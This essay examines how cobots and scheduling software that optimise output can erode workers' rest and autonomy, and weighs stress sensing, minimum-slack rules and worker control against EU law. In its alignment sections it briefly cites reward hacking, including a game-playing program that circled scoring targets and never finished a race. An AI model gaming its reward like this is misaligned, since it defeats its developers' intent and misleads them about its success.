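In one cell, the safety distance could shrink from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The formula has no term for the operator's workload, and the paper reports no measurement of it. If the operators handled every part, they probably handled about 9% more each hour. They may have had less rest as a result, but they may also have found the stops caused by passers-by a nuisance. The trial is therefore evidence that the premises describe real factories, but not that anyone suffered. Bajrami and colleagues also acknowledge that two cells are too few to generalise from.

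An optimiser can also make the work more pleasant. Sandrini and colleagues' scheduler learns from past runs which pairs of tasks make the person and the robot get in each other's way, and avoids those pairs. It shortened the process by up to 18% and kept the person and the robot further apart. In a preliminary study, people preferred it to the alternatives, partly because the robot interrupted them less. The time was saved by removing interference, which benefited everyone. Once the interference is gone, though, further savings have to come from elsewhere, and the worker's waiting time is an obvious source.

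Researchers in this field often treat that waiting as waste. According to *Grip-that-there* (2021), the literature holds that people and robots should spend little time idle to collaborate fluently. *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that people were idle for 24% of the assembly time in its tests and suggests that the robot could cut their waiting by using both arms at once. That advice is sensible for a short demonstration, but in an eight-hour shift the same 24% might be most of the rest a person gets.

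### When targets learn from output

Slack can also disappear without any new equipment, as in the earlier warehouse examples. Suppose the engineer fits the pedal mentioned earlier, so that the worker calls each housing when ready, and the arm can supply them as fast as the worker likes. The worker now controls the pace. But software sets a weekly target from recent output:

next target = current target + a × (current output − current target)

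Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the target moves towards the worker's actual output. Suppose a is 0.5 and the first target is 150 units an hour. Falling short brings a warning, so the worker aims for 4 units above the target to be safe. Each week the target rises by half that margin, or 2 units. After 15 weeks it reaches 180, the same output that the better sensing made possible, although the equipment is no faster than before. It will keep rising until the worker is down to 17 seconds per unit and has almost no slack left.

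The target rises because workers keep a margin above it to avoid the penalty for falling short. If they only met the target, the formula would leave it unchanged. The penalty therefore raises the target, even though the formula doesn't include the penalty.

This rule would also lower the target if the worker fell short for a few weeks, though the worker would receive some warnings. Under a stricter rule that never lowered the target, one exceptionally good week would leave the worker with a higher target permanently.

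Workers who expect their target to rise if they speed up have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) describes it as especially strong where workers cannot credibly threaten to leave. The employer also loses output, because people who could comfortably work faster hide it. They might produce more if the employer promised not to raise the target and they believed the promise.

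### Side effects and neglected goods

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this pattern as a negative side effect. In its example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world gives no weight to the others, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain.

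Slack is harder to protect than the vase, because the robot might have another route that avoids the vase and is just as quick. In the example cell, as long as each unit takes 17 seconds of work, producing more units in an hour always leaves the worker less time to rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several things but gives the machine an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, everything left out of the objective will be at its minimum. If one of these were above its minimum, the machine could still trade a little of it for more of what it measures, so it would not have finished optimising. In the example, the minimum is the 17-second cycle with no slack.

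Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an end state isn't necessarily bad. It can become arbitrarily bad only if the neglected good can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for the loss. Slack can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't show that the harm to the worker is unlimited. Their example of a content feed may be a better guide. As the software optimised advertising revenue and engagement, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Likewise, shortening a long, boring wait may do the worker no harm, but losing the last few seconds of slack matters a great deal.

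The philosopher Neth (2026) pointed out that the model covers only objectives that leave something out entirely, whereas a designer might include everything that matters in a simplified form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) responds to this criticism by giving conditions under which even an objective that depends on everything people value can lead to disaster. One of its examples is a railway junction with four possible settings. The software rates three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so it always chooses the crash.

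That result shows that a nearly correct objective can be disastrous, not that most are. Designers would also notice a crash immediately, but they might take months to notice a work cell that wears people out.

### Why a good measure can stop working

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing that matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation between two quantities does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other. Output per hour could look like a reasonable proxy for a well-run workplace, because well-managed factories may have both high output and contented staff. But a manager can raise output by fixing faulty tools, which may improve people's working day, or by cutting pauses, which will not. Software that measures only output can't distinguish the two.

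The risk of harm also depends on how strongly the system optimises. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that earn high scores without doing what their developers wanted, describes a typical sequence in which higher scores reflect better work early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the score no longer measures well. The survey concerns language models and similar systems, but by analogy, the first improvements to a badly organised factory cell could help everybody, while later ones could come from cutting the worker's rest.

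Proxies don't always fail. Their effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies the dangerous case as one in which a bad outcome scores higher than the best one. An objective that ignores slack does no damage in a cell where the worker never waits for the machine, for example because the parts must cool for ten minutes between steps and the worker is free to leave.

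### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares listing everything that matters in a specification with writing a contract that covers every eventuality, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as impossible in practice. People who write contracts fail to foresee some situations, find others too expensive to draft terms for, and leave out anything that a court couldn't verify. The paper concludes that mistakes in AI objectives are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

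Contracts between people work despite their gaps. Somebody hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in their way even if the contract doesn't mention it, because they know that breaking it would cost them money, damage their reputation or make them feel guilty. Law and custom fill the gaps, but a robot can't draw on them unless its designers find a way to let it.

The same applies to the pace of work. An employment contract usually fixes the hours and the pay but not the effort in each minute. When a colleague passes the housings, the two can settle the pace by custom. The colleague waits if the worker is struggling with a screw, or slows down late on a hot afternoon. A cobot with a 20-second cycle brings the next housing after 20 seconds. Replacing the colleague therefore removes a protection that was never written into the contract or the specification.

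Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on research into jobs in which only some tasks are easy to measure. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, a weaker reward for output might be better if nobody can measure exhaustion well. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) calls such effects on unrewarded goals "predictable", rather than errors in how an organisation carries out its incentive scheme.

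### Mistake or conflict of interest?

The missing terms may be an oversight, as the argument has assumed so far, or they may be deliberate. Suppose the packing station next to the cell can handle only 160 units an hour. If the cell produces 180, the extra 20 pile up on the floor every hour. Slowing the cycle to 22.5 seconds would match the packing station, give the worker nearly 6 more minutes of slack an hour and cost the employer nothing. In this case the specification is a mistake, because the employer wanted finished orders and the system maximised the cell's output instead.

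A similar mistake would be to reward the system for keeping the robot busy because a busy robot usually means higher output. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a reward that gives even slight weight to a means leads a system to stay with the means and stop pursuing the end.

Now suppose the packing station can take all 180 units and the company can sell them. The system has done exactly what the employer wanted. Describing the employer's wishes more accurately would leave the cycle at 20 seconds, because the employer and the worker want different things.

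*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the two problems direct alignment and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In an example of failed direct alignment, a developer tries to remove racial bias from hiring software by deleting applicants' race from the data, but the software infers it from names and addresses. In an example of failed social alignment, a social network's recommendations work as the operator intends but increase political polarisation, and the developer carries on after learning this.

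An outsider can't always tell from the machine's behaviour whether the employer made a mistake or has a conflict of interest with the worker, since the 20-second cycle is the same in both cases. The employer's response to learning about the problem reveals more. An employer who made a mistake will lengthen the cycle, while one with a conflict of interest will keep it, or may prefer not to find out about the problem at all.

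Much of the alignment literature concerns systems that fail the people who built them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, it circled the point-scoring targets and never finished the race. The builders had every reason to fix this because they didn't get what they wanted. Workers who lose the slack in their workday can't rely on a similar fix, because the person who can change the objective may benefit from keeping it.

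### "Employers already pay for stress"

Tired workers make mistakes and quit, and both cost money. An employer who maximises profit rather than output should therefore give workers some slack, even if the definition of safety stays the same.

This is partly true, and some invented figures illustrate the extent. Suppose each extra unit brings in €1 of profit, so the faster cycle adds €30 an hour, or €48,000 over 1,600 hours. Suppose also that faults rise from 1% to 3% of units and each costs €5 to fix, and that the worker's chance of quitting within a year rises from 10% to 30% and a replacement costs €10,000.

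| Effect of the faster cycle over a year | Employer's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Extra output | +€48,000 |
| More faults | −€31,200 |
| Higher risk of replacing the worker | −€2,000 |
| Total | +€14,800 |

The employer still comes out ahead, even though faults have tripled and the worker is three times as likely to leave. If faults rose to 5%, the faster cycle would lose money and the employer would have good reason to slow it down. So the cost of errors protects workers only when it exceeds the employer's gain from the faster cycle. It doesn't include the burden of exhaustion on the worker, their family or the health service.

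Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar limit in an economic model of firms whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to pursuing a score. Market prices discourage the diversion because useful work becomes more valuable, but they may not stop it, and investors ignore the extra risk their systems create for everyone. Pinter models lost income, not workers' stress, so the parallel is only that a market corrects the harms that reach the decision-maker.

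The correction is weaker still because harm shows up later than output. Software that adjusts the cycle every day registers the extra units at once, but exhaustion may take months to develop, and a resignation may look like an ordinary career move. Turnover can even distort learned targets. If the slowest people leave because they can't keep up, average output rises, and the next target rises with it.

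### "The manager chose the cycle"

On this view, the manager is to blame for the harm, not the cobot. The manager used better sensing to increase output but could have used it to give workers more rest.

That is correct for a machine with a fixed program, and it would be misleading to call the cobot itself unsafe. But a safety specification can still permit the harm, whoever causes it.

But the machine supplies both the options managers choose from and the information they use to choose. Bajrami and colleagues keep a safety engineer in charge of the final decision, which is a safeguard against collisions. Their system's proposal compares the new set-up with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space, so a conscientious engineer could approve it without learning that the operator will have less time to rest. With a learned target, there may be no such decision, because once somebody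 has approved the formula, the target can rise from 150 to 180 without further approval.

### "The law leaves this to employers"

A robot manufacturer can't know how long the shifts are, whether the workers rotate or how many colleagues are off sick. The employer knows these things, so it seems reasonable for product standards to cover the machine and employment law to cover the job.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of contracts partly supports this. Some contracts leave gaps on purpose so that a third party can fill them later, with better information. A safety standard that omits the pace of work could be deliberately incomplete in the same way. But EU law doesn't leave pace entirely to a third party, since its machinery rules also call for designers to avoid a machine-determined work rate.

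A deliberate gap in the safety specification is harmless only if the employer fills it, which requires knowing how the machine affects the pace of work and being able to change it. An employer who rents scheduling software may not know how it sets targets or how to stop them rising. The employer also has to want to fill the gap, which is doubtful where the faster cycle is profitable. Even if the law assigns this duty perfectly, the machine can still pass every applicable test while the worker gets exhausted.

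### "Nobody could test it"

Stress varies from person to person and from day to day, unlike the force of a collision, so a rule against causing stress could leave manufacturers unsure what an inspector will accept.

That is a good reason not to write "the robot must not cause stress" into a standard and leave it there. But the quantities in the cobot example are as easy to measure as force. Anyone with a stopwatch can measure the cycle time, the worker's time per unit and the slack. Robotics researchers already measure slack routinely, mainly to reduce it. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022), for example, defines human idle time as the time in which the person performs no action and reports it alongside the robot's.

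Choosing a limit for slack is harder than measuring it. No study has established that 9 minutes of slack an hour is too little or that 17.5 is enough, and the answer surely depends on the work. Standards bodies faced a similar difficulty when they set the pressure limits for collisions.

A required minimum of slack would also be a proxy, and an employer could meet it without giving workers a usable break. If a standard required at least 9 minutes of slack an hour, the 20-second cycle would comply, because its 180 pauses of 3 seconds add up to 9 minutes. The worker would still never have long enough to sit down.

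## Can stress, pace and autonomy be built into the specification?

Designers can build stress, pace and autonomy into the specification. They can make the system try to reduce measured stress, set a hard limit such as a minimum amount of slack, or let workers control the pace. Cobots that respond to stress have done well in short laboratory tests, but they need sensors on the worker, and EU law prohibits much of that sensing at work. A slack limit needs only a clock, though the case for it is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Letting workers control the pace requires no measurement, but raising their target can take that control away.

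### Putting a price on stress

The system described in the last section maximised output within its safety limits. A stress cost changes the objective to:

maximise Q(x) − λ × S(x)

Here Q is still the number of units per hour, S is a stress score from sensors, and λ is the number of units the designers would give up to lower that score by one point. Suppose the worker's score averages 40 with a 20-second cycle and 25 with a 22-second cycle:

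| λ | 20-second cycle | 22-second cycle | The system selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 − 40 = 140 | 164 − 25 = 139 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 180 − 80 = 100 | 164 − 50 = 114 | 22 seconds |

With λ at 1, the system counts stress but still selects the faster cycle. The protection depends on the value of λ, which the worker may never see, and anyone who can edit that value can remove it. If the employer sets the cost of stress in euros, the protection also weakens when profit per unit rises, which is likely in the busiest weeks.

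A designer can instead cap the stress score. *Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off between Human Cognitive Ergonomics* (2022) describes a cobot that monitors the worker's heart rate variability and adjusts the timing and smoothness of its movements to maximise productivity while keeping stress under a limit. *PRO-MIND* (2024) adds a camera to estimate the worker's attention and mental effort. A cap applies even when exceeding it would raise profits, but it depends on the same sensors.

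### What stress-adaptive cobots do

Morandini, Currò and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers’ Psychological States*, reviewed 23 experiments with robots that adjust to a person's state in real time. Mental workload was the most common state, in 17 of them. Seven responded to stress and two of those also to fatigue. Others responded to attention, engagement, self-confidence or the movement a person was about to make. The signals included heart rate variability, skin conductance, brain activity, pupil size, gaze and body movement. These are some of the adaptations:

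| Task | Signal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic injection moulding | heart rate variability, skin conductance, movement | took over more assembly steps when stress or fatigue was high, and suggested breaks |
| Polishing slabs | facial expressions | slowed down or paused when the person looked frustrated |
| Inspecting parts | heart rate variability, skin conductance | slowed down when stress was high and sped up when it was low |
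| Moving objects by remote control | smartwatch heart data | guided the operator's hand with force when stress was high |

Morandini and colleagues report that adaptation helped in 21 of the 23 experiments, but the benefit was often faster work. Their summary of results lists better completion times for 16 systems, but lower stress for only three of the seven systems that responded to stress.

The inspection cobot and one in an assembly experiment both sped up when the worker's stress was low. In the assembly experiment, stress fell and the work took no longer. Such a robot protects workers who are struggling, but it also gives more work to those who cope well. The remote-control system's guiding forces reduced stress but somewhat restricted the operator's freedom of movement.

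The experiments had 331 participants in total, between 4 and 45 in each, with an average age of 28. The reviewers rated 13 of the studies as high quality and none as low. But all the studies took place in laboratories and most lasted a single session, so they can't show whether workers are healthier after a year with an adaptive robot.

### One controller, step by step

Messeri, Zanchettin and Rocco (2021), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cobot that adjusts its pace to reduce stress and raise productivity together. Politecnico di Milano's *Cobots* explains the method, which borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect each other:

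1. The system estimates the worker's stress and productivity while they work.
2. It represents the trade-off as a game between two players. Player H scores more when stress is lower, and player R scores more when productivity is higher. Each can adapt to the other's goal or not, which gives four possible outcomes.
3. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could score more by changing only its own choice.
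4. A learning algorithm changes the robot's pace. It receives a reward or a penalty depending on how each change affects stress and productivity.

Some invented scores show how the game works. The first number in each cell is H's score and the second is R's:

| | R adapts (the pace eases) | R does not adapt (the pace stays high) |
|---|---|---|
| **H adapts (the worker keeps up)** | 7, 7 | 2, 6 |
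| **H does not adapt (the worker resists the pace)** | 6, 4 | 3, 3 |

When both adapt, each scores 7, and either would fall to 6 by changing course alone, so this is the equilibrium. R gains nothing by pushing harder because a stressed worker makes mistakes. But if pushing harder scored 9 for R instead of 6, the compromise would no longer be stable. The result therefore depends on how the designers convert heartbeats and finished parts into scores. Player H is also only a term in the software, and the actual worker has no say in H's scores.

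The researchers tested the controller on an assembly task against a robot that followed the rhythm the person chose and another that varied the pace only to raise the person's output. Only the full controller combined the highest productivity with a significant reduction in stress. This is some evidence that software can balance productivity and stress better than a robot that just follows the worker's pace.

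Politecnico di Milano's account assumes that performance peaks at moderate stress and suffers when people are too relaxed. A controller that targets this peak could raise a calm worker's stress to improve performance. The stress level that maximises output over a short task may not be one a person can sustain for years.

### Weak signals

Measuring output alone can't replace the sensors, because a worker may keep up with the robot while under heavy strain. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) found that how well people performed did not match how hard their bodies were working.

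But bodily signals are weak proxies for distress, since they also respond to exertion, heat and interest. In *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives*, Fant-Male and Pieters (2025) emphasise that stress is subjective, so objective measurements may miss part of it. They also note that researchers who analyse facial expressions rarely consider how these vary between cultures.

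*Socially interactive industrial robots* (Nunnari, Tsovaltzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical problems. The researchers paired a cobot with an on-screen character and used cameras to estimate the worker's pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). The raw signals had sudden spikes and gaps, and stopped when the worker turned away or moved out of view. The researchers had to filter the data and concluded that the system needs calibrating for each person.

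Twenty people also worked with the system for an hour and filled in questionnaires. Feeling in control predicted how capable and absorbed people felt, but the role of arousal was unclear. Heart rate and skin conductance mainly reflect arousal, so a cobot that relies on them could miss a loss of control that matters more to the worker.

Even a fairly accurate system for detecting distress could raise many false alarms. Suppose a worker is distressed for 10% of the shift, and the system flags 80% of the distressed minutes but also 20% of the calm ones. In 100 minutes, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 18. More than two-thirds of its alarms are false, and each one slows production. An engineer would be tempted to make the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the real distress.

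Recalibration can also hide harm. Suppose the software recalculates a worker's normal heart rate every month and counts 10 beats a minute above it as stress. If months of pressure raise the worker's usual rate from 75 to 83, the threshold rises from 85 to 93. The software then treats lasting strain as normal and reacts only to sudden changes.

A learning controller might also lower the signal without helping the worker. If the worker's heart rate rises during the fiddly steps of an assembly, the controller could assign those steps to the robot and leave the worker to watch. The signal would improve, but the worker would have what Karasek called a passive job. This is the proxy problem from the last section, with heart rate in place of output. Short experiments are unlikely to reveal the harm, because boredom and loss of skill would take time to develop.

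### When the sensor is part of the problem

A system that detects stress has to monitor the worker, and the research described earlier found that electronic monitoring tends to increase stress. Heart data may also feel more intrusive than a log of cycle times. A worker can explain a slow hour to a supervisor but may not want to explain a racing heart, which could be due to illness, pregnancy or a bad night. Morandini and colleagues warn about privacy and data security and recommend involving employees in the design.

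An employer could reduce the intrusion by processing the data on a device the worker owns, sending the robot only an instruction to slow down, and deleting the rest. But a supervisor could still see the robot slow down and guess why.

Such a system may be illegal in the EU. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement would begin in August 2026.

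Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines to include physiological and behavioural characteristics. The ban exists partly because workers have little power to refuse such systems and partly because the scientific basis for them is weak. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret the exception narrowly. A safety use has to protect life and health and meet an explicit need, and the employer can't use the data for anything else. General monitoring of well-being, including stress and burnout, does not qualify. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) likewise concludes that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited.

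The Act's preamble, however, classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. This distinction is awkward to apply to the injection-moulding cobot, which used the same sensors for stress and fatigue. A manufacturer might be allowed to sell it as a fatigue detector but not as a stress detector. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the line between emotions and physical states as thin, and expects regulators will need to examine individual cases.

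The ban restricts a technology meant to protect workers while leaving employers free to run a 20-second cycle, which can look perverse. But it also stops employers from collecting intimate data by promising a gentler robot, and they can still give workers more rest.

### A minimum amount of slack

In the earlier example, better sensing cut the cobot's cycle from 24 to 20 seconds, and a worker who needed 17 seconds per unit was left with 9 minutes of slack an hour. Suppose the specification requires at least 12 minutes. With T for the cycle time and w for the worker's time per unit, as before, this means:

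60 × (1 − w ÷ T) ≥ 12

T ≥ 17 ÷ 0.8 = 21.25 seconds

The cell now produces about 169 units an hour, some 6% less than the unconstrained 180 but 13% more than before the new sensors. Other limits give these results:

| Minimum slack per hour | Shortest cycle | Units per hour | Change from 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 20 seconds | 180 | none |
| 12 minutes | 21.25 seconds | 169 | −6% |
| 15 minutes | 22.7 seconds | 159 | −12% |
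| 17.5 minutes | 24 seconds | 150 | −17% |

Each extra minute of slack reduces output by about 3.5 units an hour. If a unit brings in €1 of profit, as in the earlier example, raising the slack from 9 to 12 minutes costs the employer about €11 an hour, before any savings from fewer faults or resignations.

A 21.25-second cycle gives the worker pauses of just over 4 seconds, which are too short for a proper rest. The employer could instead keep the 20-second cycle and stop the cell for about three and a half minutes every hour. The worker would still have 12 minutes of slack an hour and the cell would still make 169 units, because output depends only on how many minutes the person spends working. A specification could therefore require one usable break an hour without any further loss of output.

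The limit protects workers only if w is set realistically. If the engineer times the fastest worker, who needs 15 seconds, the rule permits an 18.75-second cycle. A worker who needs 17 seconds then has less than 6 minutes of slack an hour. Updating w automatically would be worse, because a worker who hurried to finish in 16 seconds would be given a 20-second cycle and have to keep hurrying. The specification should fix w at a pace that most of the crew can sustain, and allow for people slowing down late in a shift.

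A slack limit requires no sensors on the worker's body, but the evidence for any particular number of minutes is indirect. The closest support comes from the short waits in the tile task. A slack limit also does not ensure autonomy, since a worker can have 12 minutes of rest an hour and still have no choice about the order of tasks.

### Letting the worker decide

With a pedal that calls the next housing, the worker can wait because a screw has gone in crooked, their shoulder aches or they want to finish a sentence, and no sensor has to identify the reason. A scheduler can similarly let the worker choose the next task from several that are ready. In the earlier example, leaving the order open reduced output by one unit an hour out of 151.

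Experiments partly support this approach. In the tile task, people who led the robot felt a lighter workload and worked slightly faster. But in the Milan experiment, a robot that followed the person's rhythm did not combine high output with lower stress as well as the controller did. Fant-Male and Pieters describe another assembly study in which a robot that matched the person's speed reduced stress and kept production high. The tasks differed, and automatically following someone's speed is not quite the same as letting them choose when to continue, so the results don't show which is better.

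In a study that Fant-Male and Pieters cite, people with experience of cobots were happy to set the robot's speed and distance themselves, while novices preferred the system to choose. A cobot could start with cautious default settings that workers can change as they gain experience.

Research on who should hold this kind of authority is sparse. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found that only 14 dealt with who makes the decisions, while 87 dealt with psychosocial outcomes.

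Worker control also fails if the employer punishes people for using it. A picker who may pause at any time but loses shifts for missing a quota has little choice about pausing. People may also choose to press the pedal too often, for example if they are paid by the piece. A slow worker can hold up the next station unless there is room to store parts between the two stations.

| | Stress cost or cap | Minimum slack | Worker control |
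|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | the Milan experiment and seven reviewed laboratory experiments, three of which list lower stress | mainly indirect | a few short experiments, with mixed results |
| **Cost** | sensors, calibration and time lost to false alarms | 6% of output in the example | a pedal or menu, and possibly space to store parts |
| **Intrusion** | continuous data on the body or face | cycle and task times | none |
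| **Main weakness** | the signal can improve while the harm remains | pauses may be too short to use | quotas can make the choice meaningless |

Minimum slack and worker control work better together than either does alone. If the specification applies the 12-minute limit to the target instead of the cycle, the target in the gearbox cell can't rise above 169 units an hour, however fast people work. Workers can then use the pedal to go quickly for part of the hour and rest afterwards, without the target rising until no slack is left. Sensors could still be useful before installation, in tests where volunteers try several cycle times, so that the people choosing the limit don't have to guess.

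## Who decides what the machine must protect?

Employers and their suppliers mostly decide what a machine must protect, because they write its specification. Asking workers can improve the design at little cost when the employer has overlooked something, but when the employer profits from a faster pace, workers need rights they can enforce. In the EU, most of those rights are either very general or limited to people who work through apps. There is little direct evidence that such laws improve workers' health.

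### An experiment in three German firms

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) studied for the OECD whether consulting workers can lead to better design of these systems. The experiment used a simulated system in three German manufacturing firms, which Milanez altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them) discussed how the system should work. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

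The gearbox cell shows how both sides can gain. The engineer can provide the same slack through a slower cycle or an hourly break. Output is the same either way, so the employer has no reason to prefer one. The worker may care a great deal, because only the break lets them sit down. An engineer who never asks the worker could easily choose the wrong one.

Other improvements, such as more slack in total, reduce the employer's output, and discussion can't change that. The German result is weak evidence about such cases because it records what people thought of a simulated design, not the output or health of people who worked under it. People who have just negotiated a compromise also have some reason to think well of it. Milanez calls for larger studies in more sectors and countries. Studies outside Germany are particularly important because German managers are used to dealing with works councils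 that have legal powers.

### Finding out what workers want

Consultation usually involves only a few representatives, but scheduling software could in principle take account of each worker's wishes. *Participatory algorithmic management* (2022) describes a web tool that builds a personal model of a shift worker's well-being from their answers. The researchers interviewed 25 shift workers as they used the tool to rank features of a schedule or choose between pairs of schedules.

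An invented example shows how choosing between pairs can reveal what someone values. Suppose a worker's score for a schedule is:

score = a × days of notice − b × late shifts

Schedule A gives 14 days' notice and has three late shifts. Schedule B gives 7 days' notice and has one. If the worker chooses B, then b must be more than 3.5 times a, which means avoiding a late shift is worth more to them than 3.5 extra days of notice. If they also prefer 14 days' notice with two late shifts to 7 days' notice with one, then b must be less than 7 times a. Each further choice narrows the range without the worker having to assign any numbers.

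The comparisons helped workers discover preferences they had not put into words before. Some found this empowering because their employers did not consistently record or use their preferences. But some wanted a person involved in scheduling, no matter how good the model was.

Three managers, also interviewed for the study, disagreed about what makes a schedule fair. A better model of each worker would not settle this. If nobody wants to work on Saturday, somebody still has to decide whether people take turns, the newest employee works it, or parents get priority for the day off.

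*Algorithmic management isn't the problem*, a 2025 commentary by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that employers could build such preferences into the software's objective. Workers could rate tasks, name colleagues they like working with or set a minimum rest period. As with stress in the last section, the effect would depend on how much weight the preferences get. An employer who collects preferences but sets their weight alone keeps most of the control. CEPS therefore wants workers to help decide, before the employer buys the system, how much their interests count against cost and output.

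### Being asked and being able to refuse

Consultation already appears to be common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 managers in six countries. Almost two-thirds said their firms consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management software. Yet 27% of the managers who used it said workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. These answers come from managers, who may count a briefing as a consultation.

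*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before the employer installs it. It calls for collective bargaining over both the decision to introduce the software and its design.

Consultation can be enough when a harmful specification is a mistake, because the employer also benefits from correcting it. But an employer who profits from the faster cycle may hear the worker's complaint and change nothing. The worker then needs a contract or law that prohibits the specification, or a works council that can veto it.

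German works councils have some power over what the machine must protect. WZB's *Case studies report* (2023) explains that the Works Constitution Act gives them rights to information and advice about AI and algorithms, and rights of co-determination, meaning that certain decisions need their agreement. According to CEPS, a 2021 law also lets them bring in outside technical experts. Expert help matters when the machine's target is learned from data, because a works council can hardly object to a formula it doesn't understand.

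Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a logistics company whose managers were not trying to build a surveillance system, and found that power still shifted away from workers. The study divides algorithmic management into setting goals, producing data and analysing data. A works council that negotiates only the goals may overlook how the data is produced and analysed. For example, it might agree that a warehouse will use scanners to find badly stocked shelves. Managers could later use the same scans to rank the pickers, without installing a new device.

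Surveys support the idea that influence helps. *Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024) reports that Nordic workers with more influence reported fewer harms. In OECD surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, summarised in *AI and work*, consultation and training also went with better outcomes for workers. These associations do not show that influence caused the better outcomes. An employer who listens to staff probably also sets gentler targets, and people who feel listened to may judge the same pace less harshly.

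Few American workplaces have anything like a works council, so American unions have to negotiate limits on software themselves. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS bars it from dismissing drivers based solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. Software speeds up work partly because workers can be punished for what it measures, and the clause limits that punishment. UPS can still measure every stop, and supervisors can still put pressure on slow drivers. The clause shows that a strong union can win such limits, but not whether they reduce the strain on its members.

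### What EU law requires

The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety requires almost every employer to prevent all risks at work, but EPRS notes that it covers psychosocial risks only by interpretation. Member states have interpreted it very differently. Belgium, Sweden and Finland have binding rules on these risks, whereas Ireland relies on non-binding guidance. Using the same warehouse software could therefore break a specific rule in one country and only conflict with official advice in another.

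The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million and describe the main rules:

- If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.
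- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance.
- Only a human being can decide to suspend or fire someone.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

The directive also requires platforms to assess the psychosocial risks of their automated systems and bars them from using those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. These health protections apply only to employees, so the presumption of employment affects a rider's protection from stress as well as their pay.

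The rule on human decisions responds to a real problem. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. Simet and Bacciarelli also describe research in a dozen countries in which drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. Human review of suspensions won't necessarily help these drivers, because the threat of a bad rating affects them long before any suspension.

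EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. On the day before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country passes its own law, riders there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though they can sometimes win under other laws. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

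The directive helps the warehouse picker only if the picker works through a platform, but the AI Act might help even if not. It bans most inference of emotions at work and classes any AI system as high-risk if it allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks to health, and employers must provide human oversight and inform workers before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027.

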